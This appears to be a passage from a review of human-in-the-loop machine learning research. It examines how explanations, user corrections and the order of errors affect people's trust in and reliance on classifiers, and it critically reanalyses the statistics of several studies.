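A sensible person could easily do this. Suppose a classifier labels the film review "not bad at all, I laughed throughout" as negative because of the word "bad". She deletes "bad" from the classifier's features, the review turns positive, and the program appears to have learned. But "bad" may have been helping the classifier with hundreds of other reviews that she never looked at. Overfitting can happen even if she looks at more of the data. Suppose the word "Tuesday" occurs, by chance, in four positive training reviews and no negative ones, so the classifier gives it a positive weight. She sees the weight, thinks of cheap cinema tickets, finds it plausible and raises it. The same coincidence has now increased the weight twice, once through the training data and once through a person who got the idea from that data.

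A person who corrects a model case by case sees each fix work, so she has good reason to think the model is improving. Her trust rating could rise while the model's accuracy on new cases falls, and she would not see the drop on a screen that shows one case at a time.

EluciDebug's better results are consistent with this. Its classifier began with only ten labelled messages, so most sensible words were likely to help. The program also showed how many messages contained a word and which predictions changed, so people could see some of the effects of an edit on other messages. Even so, the edits brought no more improvement than a less constrained classifier could get from the same people's labels.

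Another way to avoid the problem is to have people correct something that applies to all cases. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had healthcare experts fine-tune a prediction model with the help of global explanations. The experts corrected the training data rather than single predictions. With manual controls, they could remove corrupt, biased or unimportant variables, or set upper and lower limits for a variable to exclude abnormal values. With automated controls, an algorithm looked for problems in the data and proposed corrections.

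Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, compared the two kinds of control in an experiment with 74 healthcare experts, each of whom used only one kind. Manual control significantly improved the model, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found on average. The most likely reason is that the healthcare experts added knowledge that wasn't in the data. A nurse who rules out a blood pressure of zero adds a rule that is right for every patient, whereas someone who deletes a word to fix the result for one review is mostly reacting to what the model has just shown her.

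The same researchers' user studies of this kind of model steering included 174 healthcare experts in total. The results favoured combining different types of global explanation. Experts with more experience in their field were both more confident and more effective when they used the manual controls. This is encouraging, because confidence could easily have been unrelated to the quality of the corrections, but it reflects the experts' confidence in their own corrections rather than trust in the model.

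### When the model answers first

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, also found that knowledge of the subject mattered, this time among ordinary people who saw local explanations. In active learning, people label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, as they usually do with Teso and Kersting's CAIPI. Participants in this study used details such as age, occupation and marital status to judge whether people in American census data earned more than $80,000 a year.

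The experiment assigned 12 online workers to each of three conditions. One group labelled cases without seeing the model's prediction. A second group saw the prediction and marked it right or wrong. The explanation group also saw a bar chart of the five details that had most influenced the prediction, and rated that explanation. Everyone first practised on 20 cases with the answers revealed, then taught two models in random order, with 20 cases for each. The early model had learned from only two examples and was right 50–55% of the time. The late model had already received 200 correct labels from a simulation. Both models were logistic regressions, which add up weighted details much as naive Bayes adds up words. They retrained after every answer.

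| | Labels only | Prediction shown | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model: agreement with it | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Early model: people's labels correct | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Early model: its accuracy afterwards | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Late model: agreement with it | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Late model: people's labels correct | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Late model: its accuracy afterwards | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

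The labels-only group never saw a prediction, so its agreement with the model was coincidental and gives a baseline that most studies of reliance lack. People who saw predictions and explanations agreed with the early model about 8 points more often than this group did, and with the late model about 12 points more often, but their labels were hardly any better. With only two possible answers, each label that changes to match the model becomes either right or wrong. For the late model, the averages are consistent with about 6.5 points of labels changing from wrong to right and 5.6 points changing from right to wrong. This assumes that the groups were otherwise alike, which is uncertain with 12 people in each.

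Ghai and colleagues found that, compared with seeing the prediction alone, explanations improved the labels of people who had done well in practice and worsened the labels of those who had done badly. They had expected explanations to help the people who knew least about the task. The weaker group more often accepted wrong predictions, which the researchers call anchoring, meaning that the model's answer pulls the person's judgement towards it. This fits the idea that a person needs some knowledge to notice a bad reason, and that without it, any reason makes an answer look better supported. The evidence is thin, because the p-values were 0.03 for accuracy and 0.05 for wrong agreement, and splitting a group of 12 by skill leaves only a handful of people on each side.

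None of this had a measurable effect on what the models learned. The early models improved by 12 to 14 points in every condition, and the late ones stayed within 0.2 points of where they started. Twenty labels, good or bad, are too few to change a model much when it has already seen 200. The late model also selected cases that were nearly impossible to judge, so people labeled only 54–59% of them correctly. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, labeled only 75% of the early model's cases correctly. This complicates research on trust, because active learning leads people to form their opinion of the model on the cases where it performs worst.

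After each model, people answered eight questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about whether they would trust it in actual use. In the labels-only condition, the average was 3.14 for the early model and about 3.0 for the late one, so people did not notice that the late model was much better. With explanations, the average rose from 2.42 for the early model to 2.99 for the late one. Ghai and colleagues conclude that explanations help people calibrate their trust. In this experiment, explanations did so by lowering trust in the early model. Trust in the late model was no higher than among people who had seen no predictions.

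People who saw explanations trusted the early model less than either of the other groups did, yet agreed with it most often. A researcher with only the trust ratings would have expected them to reject more of its answers. These figures are averages over small groups, and the questionnaire was about deploying the model, not about any one answer. Someone might think a model unfit for use but still go along with it on a case where they have no better idea.

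Explanations made people less satisfied with the task. Satisfaction averaged 3.31 for the early model with explanations and 4.23 without predictions or explanations, and the gap was nearly as wide for the late model. The researchers attributed this partly to frustration at seeing the model's flaws, though they didn't measure frustration. The drop appeared only among people who said they didn't much enjoy demanding thinking. Explanations also made the work feel harder, but only to people who already knew something about AI, perhaps because they read the charts more carefully.

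People's feedback on the explanations was more promising. They rated explanations of right predictions higher than those of wrong ones, so even a simple rating gives a learner usable information. They also wrote 258 comments, of which 142 were specific enough to classify. In 81 of these, people asked for a detail to count more or less, as in "Too much weight put into being married". In another 28, they asked to remove a detail, add one or reverse its effect. They usually criticised one detail at a time. CAIPI uses comments on an explanation only to learn which details are irrelevant, so it could have used at most one in five of the specific comments.

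The explanations also changed what people noticed. People who saw only predictions wrote mostly about occupation, which did not always determine the model's prediction. Those who saw the charts questioned the weight given to marital status, and some were surprised that the model treated being female as evidence against a high income. The model learned only from the labels, so the experiment did not test whether the comments would have improved it.

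### Yes or no, or a whole sentence

Written comments like these are easier to use now, because language models can take a correction in ordinary words. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of correcting descriptions of short videos. One group answered yes or no to whether each description was accurate, a second marked the wrong words, a third replaced them, and a fourth wrote whatever they liked. The 149 participants were mostly around 20 years old, and the researchers analysed data from 136 of them. Each participant had half an hour to review up to 100 clips.

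The first half of the study used, in effect, a simulated system. The researchers adapted descriptions from an existing dataset and set their accuracy in advance, so that half were right, a quarter had one error, 15% had two, and 10% were wrong throughout. People saw no explanations, and their answers changed nothing while they worked. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the feedback afterwards.

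The researchers divided each description into parts, such as the person, the action, the object and the place, and scored corrections by the share of parts that participants handled correctly. Free text scored highest overall but took longer than marking words or answering yes or no. In the final quarter of the session, participants writing free text were faster than those replacing words, but the quality of their corrections fell below that of both replacing and marking.

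The scoring somewhat favored free text, because someone who wrote a sentence could earn extra credit for adding correct details, while someone who answered yes or no got either 1 or 0. The researchers also left descriptions without errors out of the main analysis, so the results provide little evidence about overcorrection, although the overall pattern held when they put those descriptions back. They also dropped 13 people who scored below 60% on average, which makes the comparison between formats cleaner but removes the careless reviewers, whom a real system would still have to learn from.

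The two models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA, then learned to judge whether a description matched its video. The table shows how often they were right, depending on the feedback in their training data.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

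Shahriari and colleagues conclude that richer feedback makes better models, and that a plain yes or no helps enough to justify the time it takes. The second conclusion is safer. The researchers tested the models on only ten clips, so the difference of six or seven points between replacing words and free text amounts to less than one clip. Their prompt also included the reviewer's feedback next to the description. A model given the reviewer's "no" hardly needs the video, so part of the improvement may come from repeating the reviewer's verdict. A better test would use new videos that no one had reviewed.

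The researchers did not ask people whether they trusted the models, and people never saw what effect their corrections had. The studies therefore lack the opinion that EluciDebug's arrows and Ghai and colleagues' questionnaire were meant to capture, even though current models make it easier than ever to act on what people write.

The researchers also tried to get the benefits of free text without the effort, by having a language model, Llama 3, turn the simpler feedback into full sentences. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% when people had replaced the incorrect words, but lowered it from 65% to 26% when they had only answered yes or no. Reviewers who answered "no" hadn't specified what was wrong with the description, so Llama 3 often produced a plausible correction of something they had never objected to.

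## Experiments on whether explaining and correcting change trust

Several research teams have kept the model the same for every participant, by freezing it or by writing its outputs themselves. Differences in trust between groups of participants should then come from what the researchers varied, such as whether people saw explanations or could make corrections. The drawback is that people's corrections have no effect on the system they rate, though the researchers have often told them that they do.

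### What an explanation does to trust

In Teso and Kersting's study, 17 students only watched a model being trained. They first learned that a black-and-white image of three by three pixels is positive if both top corners are white. They then followed three training sessions of five rounds each. In every round, the model chose an image and predicted its class, and a knowledgeable annotator gave the right answer. The images, predictions and answers were identical in all three sessions, with the model wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

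The sessions differed only in their explanations. The first had none. In the second, the display highlighted the two pixels that most influenced the model, and from the fourth round these were the two top corners. In the third, the highlighting never settled on the corners. After each session, the students answered three yes-or-no questions.

| Students who said yes (of 17) | No explanations | Explanations that reached the rule | Explanations that did not |
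|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned to classify correctly | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| The model learned the right rule | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| I would like to check it on ten more images | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Teso and Kersting emphasise the percentages in the middle row (35%, 65% and 12%) and conclude that explanations move trust in the appropriate direction. The fall is better supported than the rise. On an exact test for paired answers, the drop from 11 students to 2 is significant at the 5% level however individual students' answers changed, but the rise from 6 to 11 cannot be significant.

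The drop is also unsurprising, because the students knew the rule and could see that the model was using the wrong pixels. Their answers to the second question mostly show that they could read the display. The first question is more informative. The model made no additional mistakes in the third session, yet only 5 students thought it had learned to classify correctly, compared with 11 who had seen the same predictions without explanations. The students who saw explanations seem to have concluded, reasonably, that its last two right answers were luck. But these explanations were accurate by design. In Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing pictures, the highlighting improved more than the model did, so the same inference would have misled people.

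The last row shows that students were least interested in further checks after seeing the explanations that failed. This is a concern for a method that depends on people continuing to check the model. Teso and Kersting interpret the result as students being very certain of their distrust. People that certain might also stop correcting the model, although the students in this study had nothing to correct.

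Smith-Renner and colleagues tested explanations on far more people and let some of them respond. Online workers imagined having to sort their boss's email and deciding whether to use a model that separates hockey messages from baseball messages. The model was a real naive Bayes classifier that stayed fixed during the task. In the first experiment, it was trained on 16 emails and classified 76.5% of test emails correctly. In the second, it was trained on 200 and classified 94.4% correctly. Each person reviewed 20 emails, of which the weaker model misclassified five and the stronger model two.

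Half of the people saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words with the most influence on the model's answer. In each half, a third gave the model no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its answer (instance-level feedback), and a third named three words that should count towards the right topic (feature-level feedback). Each experiment therefore had six groups of about 30 people. Everyone, including those who gave the model no feedback, also told the researchers what each email was about. Only 1% of these answers were wrong, so people in every group could recognise the model's mistakes.

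The study measured trust by how much people agreed with one statement, that they "would trust this model to correctly categorize" the boss's emails about the two sports. The table shows how many agreed at least slightly.

| Would trust the model | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no feedback | 57% | 30% |
| Weak model, instance-level feedback | 73% | 38% |
| Weak model, feature-level feedback | 77% | 45% |
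| Strong model, no feedback | 90% | 73% |
| Strong model, instance-level feedback | 70% | 77% |
| Strong model, feature-level feedback | 63% | 83% |

Explanations lowered trust in the weak model (p < 0.001). When people gave reasons for their frustration ratings, 81% of those who had seen explanations said the weak model was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who had not. Many complained about the highlighted words. With the strong model, 80% of people who had seen explanations called it good enough, compared with 65% of those who had not.

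Explanations seem to have helped people match their trust to the model's quality, as designers hoped. Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, 38% of people who saw explanations would trust the weak model and 78% would trust the strong one, compared with 69% and 74% of people who saw no explanations. Ghai and colleagues' explanations also reduced trust in a poor model more than they increased trust in a good one.

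Two things weaken the comparison. The weak and strong models were tested in separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. The program also highlighted the words that best separated the two topics, whichever topic they favoured, so with the weak model it sometimes highlighted words that counted against the model's answer. Some of the distrust may therefore have come from a confusing display.

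### Feedback that raised trust

Both kinds of feedback raised trust in the weak model and reduced frustration compared with no feedback. The effect was about the same with and without explanations, so seeing explanations without being able to respond was worst only because it combined two separate disadvantages.

With the strong model, the effect of feedback depended on whether people saw explanations. Among those who saw none, trust was 90% for people who gave no feedback and 63% for people who named words. This was the only difference between two groups that remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the model needs it. People who had seen the model get 18 of 20 emails right might well have wondered what was wrong with it when they had to supply 60 words.

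Trust was badly matched to accuracy in one condition. Among people who named words but saw no explanations, 77% would have trusted the weak model and 63% the strong one.

Trust and perceived accuracy may also have diverged. Smith-Renner and colleagues report that people who gave feature-level feedback on the weak model rated its accuracy lower than people who gave none, but when introducing the same results, they write that feedback made people think the model was more accurate. The share who agreed that the model could tell hockey from baseball was also slightly higher with feature-level feedback than with none, at 76% against 73% with explanations and 93% against 87% without. An average rating can fall while more people agree, if fewer of them agree strongly, so the reported test may be right, but it is weak evidence that detailed correction makes people more critical of accuracy.

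People who gave feedback had a particular reason to trust the model, since the researchers had told them it would receive their feedback after the twentieth email. When they rated it, they were thinking about a model that had supposedly just improved, though no improved model existed.

Many people expected improvement even without feedback. After the ratings, participants predicted how the weak model would now label an email it had got wrong earlier. Of the 118 people who had given feedback, 82% thought it would get the email right, compared with 53% (32) of the 60 who had given none. Seventeen of those 60 explained their expectations by saying the model would learn from its mistakes, and only eight pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. One person wrote that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms".

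The researchers had suspected that explanations would encourage this belief, because people who can explain their mistakes often learn from them. If anything, the results went the other way. Without feedback, 43% of people who had seen explanations expected the model to correct itself on that email, compared with 63% of those who had not. These figures may overstate the belief, since people had just told the researchers the right topic of 20 emails and could easily have done so again. But 47% of the 60 also rated the model as likely to do better on a new set of emails.

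After the experiments, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback to the models, as they had promised. For instance-level feedback, they added each person's 20 labelled emails to the training data. For feature-level feedback, they raised the weight of each chosen word by 20% for the topic the person had named and lowered it by 20% for the other topic.

| Average accuracy | Weak model | Strong model |
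|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After instance-level feedback | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After feature-level feedback | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Seeing explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points. Among people who gave the weak model feedback, explanations reduced the share who would trust it by more than 30 points, but the people who saw them gave corrections as useful as everyone else's. In this comparison, trust ratings therefore did not indicate how well each group corrected the model.

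This was almost inevitable for instance-level feedback, because nearly everyone knew the right topics. The result for feature-level feedback is more informative, since people had thousands of words to choose from. Explanations did affect their choices a little. With the strong model, 52% of the words chosen by people who saw explanations were among the model's top three, compared with 40% for people who did not. Choosing more of the model's top words neither helped nor hurt.

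### Feedback that lowered trust, or left it alone

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found the opposite in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They analysed data from 153 online workers who checked a simulated system for drawing boxes around human faces in photographs. Each worker reviewed three rounds of 30 images, and in 18 of the 90 the system missed a face or put a box on something else.

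Everyone judged whether each output was right. Half also corrected the mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this half that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did so. They told the other half that researchers would receive their answers at the end. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%, regardless of what anyone did.

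People who repaired boxes trusted the system less in all three cases, and also thought it less accurate. By the reported test statistics, each difference was a little under half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections, and less if it ignored the corrections. The trust score was the average of people's ratings of three statements adapted from Madsen and Gregor: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that its behavior is easy to follow.

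Another result from this experiment bears on what a trust rating can tell us. People noticed whether the system had improved or declined, and their ratings of the change differed sharply. But their trust did not differ detectably. As a verdict on the whole session this is defensible, because the number of mistakes was the same. As a guide to what to do next it is poor, because one system had just been wrong on 10% of the images and the other on 30%. (Pesenti and colleagues used a similar task to study the order of mistakes directly.)

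The 2020 experiment can't show whether repairing boxes or hearing that the system was learning lowered people's trust, because the people who did the repairs also heard about the learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In their first experiment, they split 107 people into four groups, so that some repaired boxes without hearing about updates and others heard about updates without repairing anything. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

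According to the abstract, correcting the system lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in this setting, whether or not the system improved, but that describes the 2020 experiment. In the new analysis, neither repairing boxes nor hearing about updates had a significant effect on the trust scale. The effect of repairing boxes on perceived accuracy fell just short of significance (the reported p is 0.050, but the test statistic implies about 0.057). The only significant difference between the groups was that people who repaired boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse. Accuracy estimates declined in all groups between the first round and the last.

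The experiment is also not an independent replication, because Honeycutt and colleagues reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups, probably about half of the 107 people. One reused group only judged outputs and was not told about updates, while the other repaired boxes and was told about them. Each of the two factors is therefore tested on a mixture of old and new participants, which is reasonable. But if the new participants differed from the old ones in their general attitude to such systems, that difference would look like an interaction between the factors or hide a real one.

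These results don't show that the original effect has vanished. The difference in perceived accuracy was about 0.4 standard deviations in both analyses, and the second had fewer people. The 2026 paper gives no test statistics for trust, so readers can't tell whether that effect shrank or only became harder to detect.

In the second and third experiments, a naive Bayes classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that had contributed most to each answer. To give people something to correct, the researchers made "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" count towards history instead of computer science. The classifier was right on 80% of the passages in each of three rounds.

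One group gave no feedback to the system, a second corrected the predicted subject, and a third also edited the list of words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the system would learn from their feedback. The second experiment had 144 online workers. The third had 94 computer science students and varied the order of the rounds. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. (The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the trust test in the third experiment included ten people the researchers had excluded.) People in every group mistakenly thought the system was getting more accurate, whereas the mistaken belief in the face experiment was that it was getting less accurate.

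All four experiments excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of the right outputs or more than a quarter of the wrong ones. This removed only four or five people from each of the three experiments with online workers. Almost everyone could see the mistakes, so the results apply to people who notice errors easily. They provide little evidence about people who trust a system because they have missed its errors.

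### Possible reasons for the conflict

Giving feedback raised trust among people sorting emails with a weak model, lowered it among people drawing boxes around faces, and made no clear difference to people reading textbook passages. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the effects differ, and nobody has tested the difference directly. But the weak-model email experiment and the 2020 face experiment gave significant results in opposite directions, and there are four explanations to consider.

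Honeycutt and colleagues favour an explanation based on whether the feedback is objective or subjective. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so a person who moves it is correcting the system's error. The choice of five words that best show a passage is about history is partly a matter of opinion, so a person who edits the list is teaching the system her own judgement. They acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within an experiment, and that the text system gave explanations while the face system gave little more than its answer.

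The results from their own middle group are stronger evidence against this account. People in that group corrected only the predicted subject, which was objective feedback because no passage was ambiguous, and they trusted the system about as much as people who gave it no feedback. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, the choice between hockey and baseball was just as objective, and correcting it raised trust, so objective feedback is evidently not enough to lower trust.

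In 2020, the researchers proposed that repairing mistakes makes them easier to remember. This explanation fits the results better once we consider which outputs took extra work. In the face experiment, a right output took one click and a wrong one took extra work with the boxes, so people who repaired boxes spent a larger share of their time on failures. People who named words for emails had to name three for every email, right or wrong. Those who edited word lists could find something to change in any passage. Correcting a predicted topic took hardly more effort than confirming it. Only the face experiment showed a drop in trust, as we would expect if extra work on mistakes lowers trust.

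The weakness of this account is that nobody asked participants how many mistakes they remembered, and the papers do not compare time spent on right and wrong outputs. An experiment could test the idea by making people do as much work on right outputs as on wrong ones, for instance by having them redraw every box.

Honeycutt and colleagues also cite *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that correcting objective errors causes distrust. That experiment varied which images people had to check and how the display showed the classifier's uncertainty. People who checked only images on which the classifier was confident later changed fewer of its labels and trusted it more. Everyone took part in the training, so the experiment can't show how correcting compares with not correcting. The results do suggest that people judge a classifier by the sample of its work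 they see, which is close to the idea about memory.

The wording of the trust statements may matter as much as the task. Honeycutt and colleagues asked about the system's current performance, whether it "performs reliably", while Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people "would trust" the model with future emails. A person could spend a session fixing a system's mistakes, conclude that it performs badly, and still expect to trust it once it has learned from her. That same opinion would lower the average in the first study and raise it in the second. If feature-level feedback lowered perceived accuracy in the email experiment, as the researchers report, then the two studies agree where both asked about the model's present ability. Wording can't explain why word lists and boxes gave different results, though, since Honeycutt and colleagues used the same three statements for both.

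In the 2026 face experiment, telling people about updates made no difference, but they may not have believed it. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, those who had been told about updates gave an average of 4.71 on a seven-point scale, only slightly above the neutral 4. Whether people saw the supposed result may matter more. People who repaired boxes saw up to two rounds of output from a system that had supposedly learned, and in most conditions the output was no better. People who corrected emails rated the model before seeing whether it had improved. However, people who saw the face detector improve from 70% to 90% still trusted it less than people who had repaired nothing, even though they agreed more that it was using their input.

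Effort and wording together explain most of the pattern. Correcting a system probably lowers people's opinion of its performance when the mistakes are obvious and fixing them is extra work. Only one experiment, with 153 people, found a drop on a trust scale, and the follow-up did not confirm it. The broader claim that correcting a system makes people distrust it has little support.

### Control over forecasts

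Studies of forecasting are often cited on the other side of this dispute because they found that people are more willing to use a model if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more if their forecasts were accurate.

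In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% of those who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unadjusted ones chose the model's. When people could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model. In the second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose a model they could not adjust, while 71%, 71% and 68% chose one they could adjust by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, respectively. The size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered.

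People's choice to use the model, which is a measure of reliance, did not track what they said about it. The chance to adjust the forecasts more than doubled reliance in the first experiment. But when people rated their confidence in the model and estimated its average error at the end of each experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found no differences of interest between the groups. A researcher who asked only about confidence would have missed the effect on reliance. The comparison is imperfect, because people chose before making their 20 forecasts and gave the ratings afterwards.

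In a third experiment, with 818 people, attitudes did differ. People first made ten forecasts by an assigned method. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who had to accept them, and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model without any adjustment, compared with 12% of the others. But people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they had no record of their own errors to lower their confidence in themselves. That could explain part of the difference.

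These findings do not contradict the face experiment. Honeycutt and colleagues class the forecasting task as subjective, but a student's rank has one right answer, just as a face has one location. However, nobody can see the answer when making the forecast. A person who moves a forecast from 60 to 65 is acting on a hunch to increase her own bonus, rather than fixing an obvious error to train a machine. These people also saw no explanations.

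Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, added explanations to this design. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, with help from a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. Half of the groups saw a global explanation: curves showing how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's predictions. Some people could only accept or reject the predictions, some could adjust them by up to 50 bikes, and some could change them freely.

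People were again more willing to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions. Seeing how the model worked also made them slightly more willing, but the increase was not significant. Only the first two of those three arrangements involved a choice, so this comparison includes 180 people and does not rule out a modest benefit. Still, the evidence better supports giving people some control than showing them the model's reasoning as a way to get them to use it.

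People may not use that control well. In the first round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, people who could change the forecasts freely ended up with larger errors than people who had to accept them. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles made no significant difference to their errors. In the earlier experiments, accuracy improved because people used the model at all instead of their own, much worse forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues are more hopeful about people's changes, because 68 of their 280 participants beat the model and 67 of those had access to its predictions. But the other 212 did not beat it, and with only 20 predictions each, some of the 68 would have beaten it by luck.

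## Experiments on early and late errors

The order in which people see a model's right and wrong outputs can change their opinion of it, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. Psychologists call this an order effect. It is a primacy effect if early outputs count for more, and a recency effect if late ones do. Suppose two radiologists review the same 40 films, and the model is wrong on 16 of them. One sees most of the mistakes in the first half of the session, and the other sees most of them in the second half. The first radiologist will finish with the lower opinion of the model if there is a primacy effect, and the second will if there is a recency effect.

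Explanatory interactive learning could easily produce such effects because the program chooses what the person sees, usually the items on which the model is least certain. If the retraining works, the mistakes also come mostly at the start. Pesenti and colleagues cite an argument by Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso that this selection favours items that are easy to learn, which may lead people to trust the model too much. By contrast, Ghai and colleagues' late-stage model picked cases that were nearly impossible to judge.

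The remedy depends on when the effect arises. If the order of errors within a session matters, shuffling the items should help. If an earlier session affects how people view a retrained model, each new version would need new reviewers, which would cost far more.

### First impressions of a video search tool

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, asked students to use 30 cooking videos to work out whether kitchen staff had followed each of nine rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple. The students could search for an action, an object and a place, and a trained model sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. They could also watch the videos.

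The model was good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and poor at others, such as pineapples. Of the nine rules, four depended on its strengths, four depended on its weaknesses, and one was an attention check. The researchers recruited 116 students and analysed the 110 who passed the check. About half of the students began with the rules that depended on the model's strengths, and the others began with those that depended on its weaknesses. Within each order, about half saw explanations, which marked the parts of a video behind the model's answer and showed what it had detected there.

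Students who saw the model's strengths first judged more rules wrongly than those who saw its weaknesses first, by about half a standard deviation. But the students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the model recognised the things it was good at. Nourani and colleagues conclude that early successes led people to rely on the model too much, while early failures led them to rely on themselves.

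So the students who had a more accurate view of the model's strengths did worse work. A researcher who saw only their estimates of the model's accuracy might have expected them to do better.

The evidence for overreliance is indirect, because the researchers reported one error rate for all the rules together rather than how often students accepted a wrong search result. Students who began with the strengths also reached the difficult rules last, in an online task for course credit, so some of their extra mistakes may have come from tiredness. The researchers also note that these students reported using the explanations more. But only 54 students saw explanations, and the reported degrees of freedom imply that the researchers analyzed each student's three ratings as if they came from three people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

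Explanations did not reduce mistakes in either order. Students predicted whether the model would match a picture to a search, and they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. Students who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one result. It also describes earlier studies with similar findings. Kim, Yang and Zhang found that early errors reduced people's reliance on an algorithm, while late errors reduced it only temporarily. Nourani, King and Ragan found that a bad first impression lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they went along.

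### Early and late errors in one session

The students in the cooking video study chose what to look at and could not correct the model. Pesenti and colleagues wanted a task closer to real correction, so they had people confirm or move a simulated system's boxes on blurred faces. They scored feedback accuracy and agreement by how much the boxes overlapped.

In the first experiment, 359 online workers each reviewed the same 40 photographs, with six seconds for each. The model's box was right on 24 of them. Half the photographs were easy and half were hard, as judged by how well people in a pilot study had placed the box. The groups differed only in the order in which they saw the photographs.

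| | Errors mostly early | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy, first half | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Model's accuracy, second half | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Feedback accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, easy photographs | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, hard photographs | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rating of the model (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

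The order of the errors made a clear difference only on hard photographs with wrong boxes, where people who had seen most of the errors early agreed with the model less than the other two groups did (p < 0.001 against late errors, p = 0.027 against evenly spread ones). Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect. The pattern fits their interpretation better than it fits tiredness. If people had become careless as the session went on, the group with evenly spread errors should have fallen between the other two, but it matched the group with late errors.

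The effect is small in practice. Each person saw eight hard photographs with wrong boxes, and the effect came mainly from the four boxes that covered part of the face. Confirming one of these four boxes instead of correcting it perfectly raises agreement by 0.75, so a gap of 0.05 across the eight photographs is what we would see if late errors led half the people to confirm one more wrong box each in the whole session.

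It may also be harsh to call this a bias, because people who had just watched the model misplace 12 of 20 boxes had good reason to doubt it when they couldn't make out the face themselves. Although they agreed less with wrong boxes, their corrections were not noticeably better overall. Feedback accuracy was 0.76 whether the errors came early or late.

The one other significant difference was in feedback accuracy on wrong boxes, which was 0.70 for people with late errors and 0.67 for people with evenly spread errors. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people had more practice by the time they reached the late errors, or that the difference was noise. Each group also saw its photographs in one fixed sequence, so a quirk of that sequence, such as a confusing photograph straight after several obvious ones, could be mistaken for an effect of early or late errors.

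### Why the ratings stayed level

After the session, people's average ratings of the model were almost identical across the three groups (p = 0.909). Pesenti and colleagues infer that people were unaware that the order had affected them. The questionnaire can't show this, because its questions were about the model, not people's own decisions.

A shortage of participants probably doesn't explain why ratings were similar after early and late errors. The gap in agreement on hard photographs was about half a standard deviation. A difference that large in the ratings would probably have shown up, since their spread makes a true difference of more than about a third of a standard deviation unlikely.

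A better explanation is that the rating covers the whole session, while behaviour changed on only eight of the 40 photographs. A drop of 0.05 in agreement on those eight lowers a person's average over all 40 by only 0.01, so even a rating that followed overall agreement perfectly would not have shown the change. Equal ratings also matched the model's overall accuracy, which was the same for everyone.

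The timing of the questionnaire may also have contributed. People with early errors saw six of their eight hard, wrong boxes in the first half of the session, but they rated the model after a second half in which it was right 80% of the time. Any early distrust could have faded by then. A short questionnaire halfway through would have tested this.

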